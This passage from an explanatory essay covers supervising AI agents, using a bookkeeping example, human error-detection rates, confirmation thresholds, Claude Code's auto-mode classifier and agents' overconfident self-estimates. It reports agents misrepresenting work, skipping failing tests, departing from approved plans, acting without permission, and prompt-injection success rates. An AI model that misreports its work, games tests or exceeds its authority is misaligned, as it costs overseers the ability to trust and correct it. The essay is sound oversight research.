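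For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into a new display and compared it with the original. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. But the reported accuracy figures imply that they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the original. A row of green ticks may have reassured them, even though some of the ticks were wrong.

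### What detection rate to assume

Several other experiments give comparable figures. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman and Murali asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about how a program should behave. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers planted errors in them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients.

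People also miss many errors in work done without AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors.

| People checking | Errors they could catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 36 programmers | Hidden defects in an agent's code | 39% |
| 12 technology employees | Wrong answers from a web agent | 54% |
| 86 programmers | Incorrect AI-written assertions | 49% |
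| Experts | Planted errors in AI ratings of videos | 44% |
| Doctors | Planted errors in AI-drafted messages | about 25–33% |
| 522 peer reviewers | Major errors in a study, no AI | 29% |

A company that has not measured its own detection rate should probably assume about 40%, and would need evidence to assume 90%. The detection rate also has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, since a checker who rejects everything catches every error. The video experts wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. The programmers judging assertions got 26% of the correct ones wrong, which made them only moderately better than random guessing.

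The bookkeeper may do better than 40%. Most of the people in these experiments were checking unfamiliar material in a few minutes, with little at stake, while the bookkeeper knows the suppliers and can compare balances with their statements. But if the agent fails only one month in twenty, the bookkeeper may be less alert than people in the experiments on agents, where errors were very common. Half the answers in the third web study were wrong, and two thirds of the coding tasks began with faulty code.

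When a person catches only a small share of the errors, AI agents may have caught many of the rest. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the working agents' errors. The agents caught many of the others through code and logs. The person more often found problems that required scientific judgment or a look at the plotted results.

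### Which older findings have been tested on agents

The experiments on agents support the older research on overconfidence. People accept plausible results from an agent, feel sure of them, and mistake activity for checking. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also found that people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs avoided more of the traps, but focused on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the traps around it.

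Other findings still come only from studies of older automated systems. The agent experiments described here took place in short sessions, so they can't show whether people who delegate a job for months lose the ability to do it. They also didn't vary how often the agent failed while keeping the task the same, so they don't directly show how far the detection rate falls as errors become rarer. Neither the 70% threshold nor the trade-off between routine performance and recovery has been tested with agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people often assume findings about reviewing AI suggestions apply to autonomous actions, but researchers have rarely tested this.

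*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its results and should supervise it while it works. Watching it work would reveal some errors that a finished result hides. But continuous supervision brings back the problem Bainbridge described, and it might take the bookkeeper as much time as the agent saves. Reviewing the work at checkpoints avoids hours of watching and still lets the bookkeeper see how each part was produced.

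### Ways to catch more errors

The most promising change is to replace a general instruction to "check the work" with specific tests. The invoice company can list the kinds of error it found in its pilot and write a test for each. For example, the bookkeeper could pick an invoice that a credit note fully cancels and confirm that it adds nothing to the supplier's balance. Writing the list might take a few hours, and the bookkeeper still needs time to look for errors that aren't on it.

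Putting the evidence beside each claim makes checking faster. If the agent links every match to the invoice and the delivery note, the bookkeeper doesn't have to search for them. People engage more when checking takes less effort, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. But faster checking didn't raise the detection rate in the third web study, and Kaufman and Murali found that written explanations brought no overall benefit. The links show only the evidence the agent used, so someone has to look separately for invoices it left out.

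Forming a judgment before seeing the agent's answer has better support. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which making people engage with a task first reduced their reliance on wrong AI answers, though it took more effort. Doing this for the whole invoice job would take four hours and remove the reason to delegate. The bookkeeper could instead reconcile two of the 20 suppliers by hand each month before opening the agent's version, which takes about 24 minutes and costs $20. A mistake with a single supplier has only a 10% chance of being in those two, but a misunderstanding that affects every supplier would almost certainly show up. Reconciling by hand also keeps the bookkeeper in practice. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift.

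The company can measure the bookkeeper's detection rate by planting errors, such as changed balances, in a copy of the agent's work. Planting two errors a month gives 24 trials a year. If the bookkeeper catches 12, the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 71%, which is wide but rules out a detection rate of 90%. The size of the planted errors affects the result. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

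Telling people what they missed may also help them improve. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They aimed their checks better, without checking more often. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain.

Planted errors have drawbacks beyond the time they take. Someone has to remove them all before the company pays a supplier. Bainbridge warned that making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in it. The earlier calculation shows how this could happen with an agent that succeeds 99% of the time. If the company plants an error in one job in ten, and the bookkeeper becomes as suspicious as that error rate would justify, the detection rate rises from 42% to 85%. But the bookkeeper also redoes 17% of correct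 results instead of 1%. This added suspicion costs about $31 more per job and prevents only about $8 of losses. Telling the bookkeeper how many errors are planted, and how often the agent really fails, should reduce this effect.

The company should also ask the bookkeeper after each check how thorough it was. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. These ratings worked best when compared with the same person's usual rating, because people use the scale differently. If a bookkeeper who normally reports a 4 reports a 2, a second look at that month's reconciliation would be worth the extra half hour.

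## Which actions a person should confirm

A final check comes too late if the agent has already paid the wrong supplier. An action like this needs a confirmation point, where the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts. The company should require confirmation for only a few actions, because each approval takes somebody's time, and people who have to approve too many actions stop reading the requests.

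### When a question is worth asking

The agent should ask before an action if

chance the action is wrong × loss the question would prevent × chance the person notices > cost of the interruption

Suppose the invoice job now ends with the agent paying the suppliers, so a silent failure costs $20,000 instead of $2,000. The company has already split the job into five checked parts, which raises the success rate to 90%, and the bookkeeper's final check catches 90% of the remaining failures. About one job in 100 still ends in a wrong payment. Delegating therefore costs about $260 per job, including $209 from wrong payments, so it would be cheaper to pay the bookkeeper $200 instead.

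The company then adds one confirmation. Before any money leaves the account, the bookkeeper spends 18 minutes ($15) comparing the payment list with the bank details on file and with last month's payments. If this catches nine in ten of the errors that got past the final check, d rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the expected cost falls to about $89. By the rule above, the question is worth roughly 1% × $19,800 × 0.9, or about 12 times what it costs. (The loss prevented is $19,800 because someone still has to redo the job for $200.)

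| Share of remaining errors the confirmation catches | Overall detection rate (d) | Expected cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 0.90 | $260 |
| 10% | 0.91 | $254 |
| 40% | 0.94 | $192 |
| 90% | 0.99 | $89 |

Even a poor confirmation is better than none here. But if the person catches 40% of errors, which is closer to what experiments on checking have found, delegating saves very little compared with doing the job by hand.

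The loss a question would prevent also depends on later checks, so a confirmation just before an irreversible action can make earlier questions unnecessary. If the agent asked the bookkeeper about every step, each question would take a minute of the bookkeeper's time, which costs 83 cents. With the payment confirmation in place, an error rate of 1% per step costs the company about 41 cents per step, so asking would cost more than it saved even if the bookkeeper noticed every mistake. Without the payment confirmation, errors would cost about $2.19 per step, and asking could save money.

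### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing.

Horvitz chose between these by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their chances. If p is the chance that the user wants the action, then

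expected utility of acting = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted one)

The same calculation for doing nothing gives another straight line, and the two lines cross at a threshold p*. Above p*, the program should act. Asking the user adds a third line. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted one, so it is the best choice between two thresholds.

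For example, suppose the agent could pay a supplier early and earn a $50 discount. A wrong payment would lose $2,000, and asking a person to confirm costs $5. Let p be the chance that the payment is right.

| Option | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Pay | 50p − 2,000(1 − p) |
| Ask someone who always answers correctly | 50p − 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 |

The agent should do nothing if p, the probability that the payment is correct, is below 10%, ask if it is between 10% and 99.75%, and pay without asking if it is higher. If the person notices only 40% of wrong payments, asking is best only when p is between about 96.4% and 99.4%. At 80%, the agent should then neither ask nor pay, because the person would approve too many wrong payments for a $50 discount to be worth it.

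How much a question disrupts someone depends on when it arrives. Horvitz found that people wanted LookOut to wait longer before offering help when a message was long, so he had the program do that. The invoice agent could likewise save its questions until the bookkeeper finishes their current task. Horvitz also recommended that a program do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, the invoice agent can draft a doubtful payment without sending it.

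LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly, without putting a value on each outcome. A company has to do something similar, since it rarely knows p for a particular action. An agent could estimate p itself and ask when unsure, but only if its estimate is reliable.

### Ranking actions by what a mistake would do

The company usually does know how bad a mistake would be. It can rank actions by how hard they are to undo, how many people they affect and how much they cost:

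| Action | If it is wrong | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing has changed | No |
| Edit the draft reconciliation | Restore the saved version | No |
| Email one supplier about a missing note | Send an apology | At first |
| Email all the suppliers | Send 20 apologies | Yes |
| Delete old records | Hope there is a backup | Yes |
| Publish the accounts online | Others may already have copied them | Yes |
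| Pay a supplier | Ask for the money back | Yes |

The destination can matter more than the type of action. Sending a file to the company's accountant is routine, but sending the same file to a public website could be a serious leak. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets Claude Code, the company's coding agent, work on all of his own code without asking him. When the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he goes back to checking each item himself.

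It also matters who chose the target. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. If the owner of the invoice company says "pay Smith" and the files contain two Smiths, the agent should ask which one, even if the amount is small.

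The company can often make an action safer instead of asking a person to confirm it, which reduces the loss without relying on anyone's attention. It can keep deleted files in a folder for 30 days and hold payments until the next morning so that there is time to cancel them. A spending limit should apply to the day's total, because an agent can lose as much through many small payments as through one large one.

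### What Claude Code asks about

Anthropic has changed when Claude Code asks for confirmation. According to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked before it changed any file or ran any typed command. This was cautious, but users couldn't start a long task and walk away.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode the agent can freely read and search files. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where version control (software that keeps earlier versions) lets the user review or reverse the changes. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including terminal commands and requests to websites. It blocks actions such as mass deletion, switching off security logs, using passwords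 the agent happened to find, and changing shared systems.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. The classifier should never approve sending private data outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

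The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent can give a persuasive reason for a dangerous action. Such a reason could also mislead a person approving the action, so the bookkeeper should see the payment list as the bank will process it, beside the details on file, before reading the agent's account of why the list is correct.

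In tests that Anthropic commissioned, hidden malicious instructions succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 5.83% when it ran in Codex's Auto-review mode. None of the 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, but even when nothing reviewed the models' actions, the rate for Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. Most of the difference between the companies therefore came from the models, and a confirmation policy that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for another.

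### Why frequent prompts stop working

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 3% of commands were unsafe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

The better evidence comes from a test with 1,053 paid participants, also reported by Anthropic. The participants used the agent in a practice environment without knowing what the researchers were measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

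The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the participants caught only six of those. Adding human confirmation to the automated check would have raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point. Participants might take more care with their own files, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its new default is safe. But the drop within sessions fits older research on people who supervise reliable machines.

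Because of this decline, each extra prompt makes the others less useful, and the confirmation rule can be used to estimate by how much. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading a prompt takes five seconds, or 7 cents of the bookkeeper's time. If the bookkeeper catches 17% of dangerous commands, a prompt is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $410. If the bookkeeper catches 5%, that threshold rises to about $1,400. Reading 200 prompts would also take nearly 17 minutes, about as long as the careful look at the payment list.

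People also turn prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a typed command. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allow some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. If a company has the agent ask about every action, its staff may turn the prompts off entirely.

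The classifier isn't a replacement for a careful person. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic describes switching from careful manual review to auto mode as "arguably a regression". An automated check is best for the many minor actions, so that people can concentrate on the few important ones.

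### Approving plans, approving actions and interrupting

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds, but they do seem to read them. Each task has only one plan to read, and it describes the work in terms of what the user wants.

Approving a plan is also cheap. If the agent misunderstands one invoice job in ten, as in an earlier example, the success rate falls from 90% to 81%. With the payment confirmation in place, each extra failure costs about $400, so misunderstandings cost an average of $36 per job. The bookkeeper can read the plan in five minutes, which costs $4 and saves an average of $18 per job if it catches half of the misunderstandings.

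A plan can't cover details that the agent hasn't found yet, such as a changed bank account number on an invoice, and the agent may not follow the plan. The bookkeeper can catch both problems when approving a payment, because they see the actual amount and account. The bookkeeper therefore needs to approve the plan and the payments, but not the hundred steps in between.

The other option is to let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Experienced Claude Code users move in this direction, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which reproduces the findings of a February 2026 Anthropic study. As jc-aiwiki summarises it, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

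Experienced users may have learned when to step in, but they may also give the agent harder work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt more often during complex tasks. The figures also don't measure how many of the agent's mistakes they failed to stop.

Watching an agent is easiest when it works in short bursts. In the study, half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than people can keep their attention on a quiet display. Interrupting also comes too late to stop an action that takes effect at once, such as a payment. Watching and interrupting therefore suit work that the company can undo, and the agent needs a stop button that works immediately.

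Anthropic concluded that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, as quoted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). One of its comparisons was with METR's five-hour time horizon. An agent with that 50% horizon still fails about half of five-hour tasks, so users' caution may be sensible.

### What goes wrong when people delegate

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied failures from the user's point of view. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI model then searched the posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. They left out complaints that an agent simply wasn't capable of the work. The search found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 types and seven groups:

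| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Takes a consequential action without asking |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
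| Exposed information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the measure | 1.9% | Skips a failing test instead of fixing the code |

On Reddit, users complained about agents that failed to ask (276 cases) more than three times as often as about agents that asked too much (81). They also reported 763 cases of agents departing from the expected course of work, including from plans the users had approved. These counts measure how often people post about each failure, not how often it happens. In a follow-up survey, the types of failure that 73 experienced users had met most often were not the ones most common on Reddit.

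Each survey participant read descriptions of five types of failure and rated their severity. Unnecessary questions averaged 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing security controls. The types participants rated most serious, including failing to ask before a consequential action and reporting work the agent hadn't done, were also generally the ones they thought hardest to notice. If they are right, a person watching an agent would miss many of the most serious failures, so the company should put a barrier before the dangerous action.

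Users' most common long-term fix was to change the agent's instructions. For failures involving authority, they tended to change what the agent could do without permission, which is safer because an agent can ignore an instruction. One participant now inspects the file changes before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary.

Another safeguard limits time and repetition, and requires approval before the agent expands a task. This would help with the most frequently reported failure, an agent that keeps running without making progress. One such agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. The invoice agent, which normally costs $5, could stop and ask after spending $15.

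Mittal and colleagues recommend that people supervise changes to the terms of the task instead of approving every action. The invoice agent could match invoices without asking, but it would need approval to reopen a closed month or change a supplier's bank details, because nobody had agreed to either.

### Loosening the rule as evidence grows

A company can start by requiring more confirmations than it expects to need, then reduce them as the agent proves reliable. Utah is doing this in a pilot of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

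Nolla Health's system can choose only from a list of preapproved treatments. It doesn't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). To reach the next stage, the company must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

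The agreement rate is the more informative test in the first stage. A system that would agree with physicians only 90% of the time has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on its first 100 cases. The absence of serious harm is weaker evidence, because 100 cases are too few to rule out a 3% rate of serious harm, and the physicians would stop many harmful prescriptions anyway. Physicians may also agree too readily if they see the system's choice before making their own.

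Sampling finds rare problems slowly. If one prescription in 100 were harmful and physicians checked a tenth of them, they would have a 95% chance of checking a harmful one only after about 3,000 prescriptions had been issued. Physicians in the pilot will therefore also review every case that involves a side effect.

The invoice company could follow the same stages. At first, the bookkeeper approves every payment. Later, the agent pays small amounts to known suppliers without asking, and the bookkeeper reviews these payments the next day. Eventually the bookkeeper checks only a sample of them, but still approves large payments and any change of bank details.

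The confirmation rule shows how much evidence each stage needs. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 30 seconds approving a $100 payment, which costs 42 cents, and notices 90% of wrong payments. Asking for approval is no longer worthwhile if fewer than about one payment in 216 is wrong. Showing that the error rate is that low with 95% confidence takes about 650 payments without an error, or nearly three years at 20 payments a month. If the company could usually recover the money and would lose only $20 per wrong payment, it would need about 130 payments, or less than seven months.

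The full payment list puts $20,000 at stake, and confirming it for $15 is worthwhile unless fewer than one list in about 1,200 is wrong. Showing that errors are that rare would take almost 300 years of monthly lists, so the company should plan to keep this confirmation permanently.

A record of approvals is weak evidence that actions are safe unless the reviewer checked them carefully. If a person notices only 13.6% of dangerous actions, 300 approvals without a refusal are compatible with about 7% of the actions being dangerous. Before dropping a confirmation, the company should have someone independently audit a sample of the approved actions.

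### When to tighten it again

Evidence that an agent does one kind of task well doesn't show that it can do another. In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so a good record with one class doesn't shorten the review for the next. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) also bars the company from using its exemption for services outside its proposal, and the state can end the pilot at any time.

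The invoice company should therefore confirm every foreign payment when the agent starts paying foreign suppliers, even if it has paid domestic ones correctly for a year. The company can leave its process for domestic payments as it is. A new model or a change to the harness affects everything the agent does, so a person should approve all payments again until the agent passes new tests. The same applies if the agent gains a new power, such as access to a second bank account.

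The company should also bring back confirmation for a kind of action after a serious mistake, a steady rise in corrections, or signs that the bookkeeper has stopped noticing planted errors. In the last case, more prompts would make things worse, so the company should ask the bookkeeper fewer other questions or have someone else do the confirming.

The company should write these triggers down before it needs them. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less severe on a five-point scale than people who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. Some may have learned how to deal with it, but others may have just got used to it. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, regardless of how anyone feels about the agent. The invoice company could similarly set its payment software to require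 approval for every payment after two corrections in a month.

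## Using the agent's own estimate of its chances

If the invoice company knew in advance which jobs its agent would get right, it could delegate those and leave the rest to the bookkeeper. The easiest way to estimate this is to ask the agent for its percentage chance of success. The company can use an estimate made before the job to help decide whether to delegate it. An estimate made at a checkpoint can help it decide whether the agent should carry on, ask for help or hand over the rest, and one made at the end can help it decide how long the bookkeeper should spend checking.

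### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the jobs it gives an 80% chance will succeed. Discrimination is how well its estimates separate likely successes from likely failures. An agent that gives every job a 90% chance and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in choosing jobs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes this limitation for any forecast that never varies. An agent that gives 99% to every job it gets right and 98% to every job it gets wrong is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly.

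Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting the estimates into bands, such as 80–89%, and comparing each band's average estimate with its success rate. The average gap, weighted by the number of estimates in each band, is the expected calibration error. They measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The AUROC is about 0.5 for random guesses and 1 when every success received a higher estimate than every failure.

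The Brier score reflects both qualities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the estimate for job i, and y_i is 1 if the job succeeded and 0 if it failed. A lower score is better, and estimating 50% for every job scores 0.25. If an agent succeeds at rate S, estimating S for every job scores S × (1 − S), which is 0.09 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. An agent's own estimates are worth having only if they score lower than this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which follows Rabanser and colleagues, subtracts the Brier score from 1, so a higher number is better in that paper.

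### When an estimate saves money

Take the version of the invoice job in which a silent failure costs $20,000. The company splits the job into five checked parts, and nobody confirms the payments. The agent costs $7 with repeats, and the bookkeeper's final check costs $25 and catches 90% of failures. An average failure then costs $2,180, and the break-even success rate is 92.3%. Suppose that the agent states before each of 100 jobs whether it is confident:

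| | Jobs | Right | Success rate | Cost per job if delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 70 | 66 | 94% | $157 |
| Not confident | 30 | 24 | 80% | $468 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% | $250 |

Delegating every job costs about $250 a job, delegating none costs $200, and delegating only the confident ones costs about $170.

The agent doesn't need to be very good at estimating its chances. Its AUROC is only 0.67. If it gave 94% to the first group and 80% to the second, its Brier score would be 0.086, compared with 0.090 for giving 90% every time. That small improvement saves about $30 a job because the break-even rate lies between the two groups' success rates. Without the estimates, the company would delegate nothing and pay the bookkeeper $200 every time.

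When both groups are on the same side of the break-even rate, the estimate doesn't help decide which jobs to delegate. If the bookkeeper also confirms the payment list, the break-even rate falls to 62%. Delegating everything then costs about $87 a job, and holding back the doubtful jobs raises the cost to $109. (These figures use a success rate of exactly 90%, so they are slightly lower than the earlier ones.) The estimate also doesn't make up for a poor check. If the final check catches only 40% of failures and nobody confirms the payments, delegating only the jobs the agent is confident about costs about $566 a job.

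Estimates the agent makes after finishing a job could help the company decide which results need a longer check. Suppose that another half hour of checking raises the detection rate from 90% to 99%. If a silent failure costs $2,000, the extra time pays for itself only when a result has more than about a 15% chance of being wrong. If the agent's final estimates sorted the jobs as well as the earlier estimates did, the bookkeeper should spend the extra half hour only on the 30 doubtful results. If a silent failure costs $20,000, the extra half hour is worthwhile for all 100 results.

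### What agents predict about their own work

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. For estimates made before the work began, the second copy could read the existing code but not run or change it. For estimates made afterwards, it could read the finished solution, and in one variant the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

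| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was far too high. Claude Opus 4.5's best Brier score was 0.26 (lower is better), but predicting its average success rate of 27% each time would have scored 0.20. For the other two models, predicting their average success rates would also have scored better than their own estimates.

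Reading the finished solution didn't help the models tell successes from failures. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it, although with only 100 tasks the drop could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution raises the models' confidence. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the initial estimate was 45% because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the model read the tidy finished code, but the code failed.

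Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so they distinguished the two no better than before. For the other two models, the estimates fell further for bad solutions, though again this could be chance. Looking for bugs cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. At that price, the invoice company might as well ask the agent to find errors in a reconciliation rather than ask whether it is correct.

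Asking several models gave little protection against wrong predictions. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

### Whether more capable models judge themselves better

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, but in the Claude family it seemed to improve with general ability, and overconfidence fell steadily.

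A second experiment offered each model nine work contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered, while one that accepted everything would earn nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions made sense given their estimates, so errors in the estimates reduced their earnings.

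Later studies still find overconfidence. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had three models predict their success on 100 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. They ran each model 32 times on every task to measure its true success rate. GLM-5.2, a leading model with freely available weights, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. One of the small models predicted an 88% chance of success on a task that it failed all 32 times.

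GLM-5.2 was clearly the least overconfident of the three, but its estimates had a Brier score of 0.21. It completed 73% of the tasks, so estimating a 73% chance of success for every task would have scored 0.20 or better.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for discrimination on mathematics problems. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry conjectures that it had at least an even chance of resolving. After they removed those that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave these an average chance of 62% and solved nine, or 10%.

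| Stated chance | Problems | Average estimate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's percentages were very poorly calibrated, but they ranked solved problems above unsolved ones more often than chance would (AUROC 0.71). The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for 17 problems would have done well to start with those 17. However, several of the nine solutions shared a method, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent successes.

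Part of the overconfidence probably comes from letting the model choose the problems. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the problems with the highest estimates will mostly be ones it overrated. The invoice company would see the same effect if it asked the agent to choose which of the bookkeeper's duties to take over.

### Whether estimates improve as the work proceeds

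An agent learns about a task by doing it, but its estimates of its chances do not reliably improve as it works. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for an estimate after every action on 499 software tasks. Only four were significantly better at the end than after the first action at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went. They quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, which helped at first, but then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Models that reason before they answer did no better than the others.

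Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell as the work progressed. They asked a second copy of the model to estimate the chance of success when the work was a quarter, half and three quarters done, and Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%. But the estimates fell by almost the same amount for successes and failures. The model looked better calibrated on average halfway through only because it had lowered its estimates for both.

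The difference may come from whether the agent or a separate copy of it does the judging. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it, which a separate copy lacks. Using search tools can also inflate confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found severe overconfidence in agents that use them, and attributes it to noise in the retrieved information.

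A fall in the agent's estimate from 90% to 70% halfway through the invoice job therefore isn't a good enough reason to stop, unless past jobs with the same fall went badly. Testing the work at the checkpoint gives better evidence than the agent's opinion of it.

### Why step confidences cannot be multiplied

Combining an agent's confidence in each step can give a misleading estimate for the whole task, because an early doubt tends to disappear from later answers. If the agent is unsure which of two suppliers sent an invoice and picks one, every later step may follow neatly from that choice. Suppose it gives its confidence in the five parts of the job as 99%, 60%, 99%, 99% and 99%. The last figure is 99% and the average is 91%, and neither shows how doubtful the result is. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) criticizes using either the last figure or the average.

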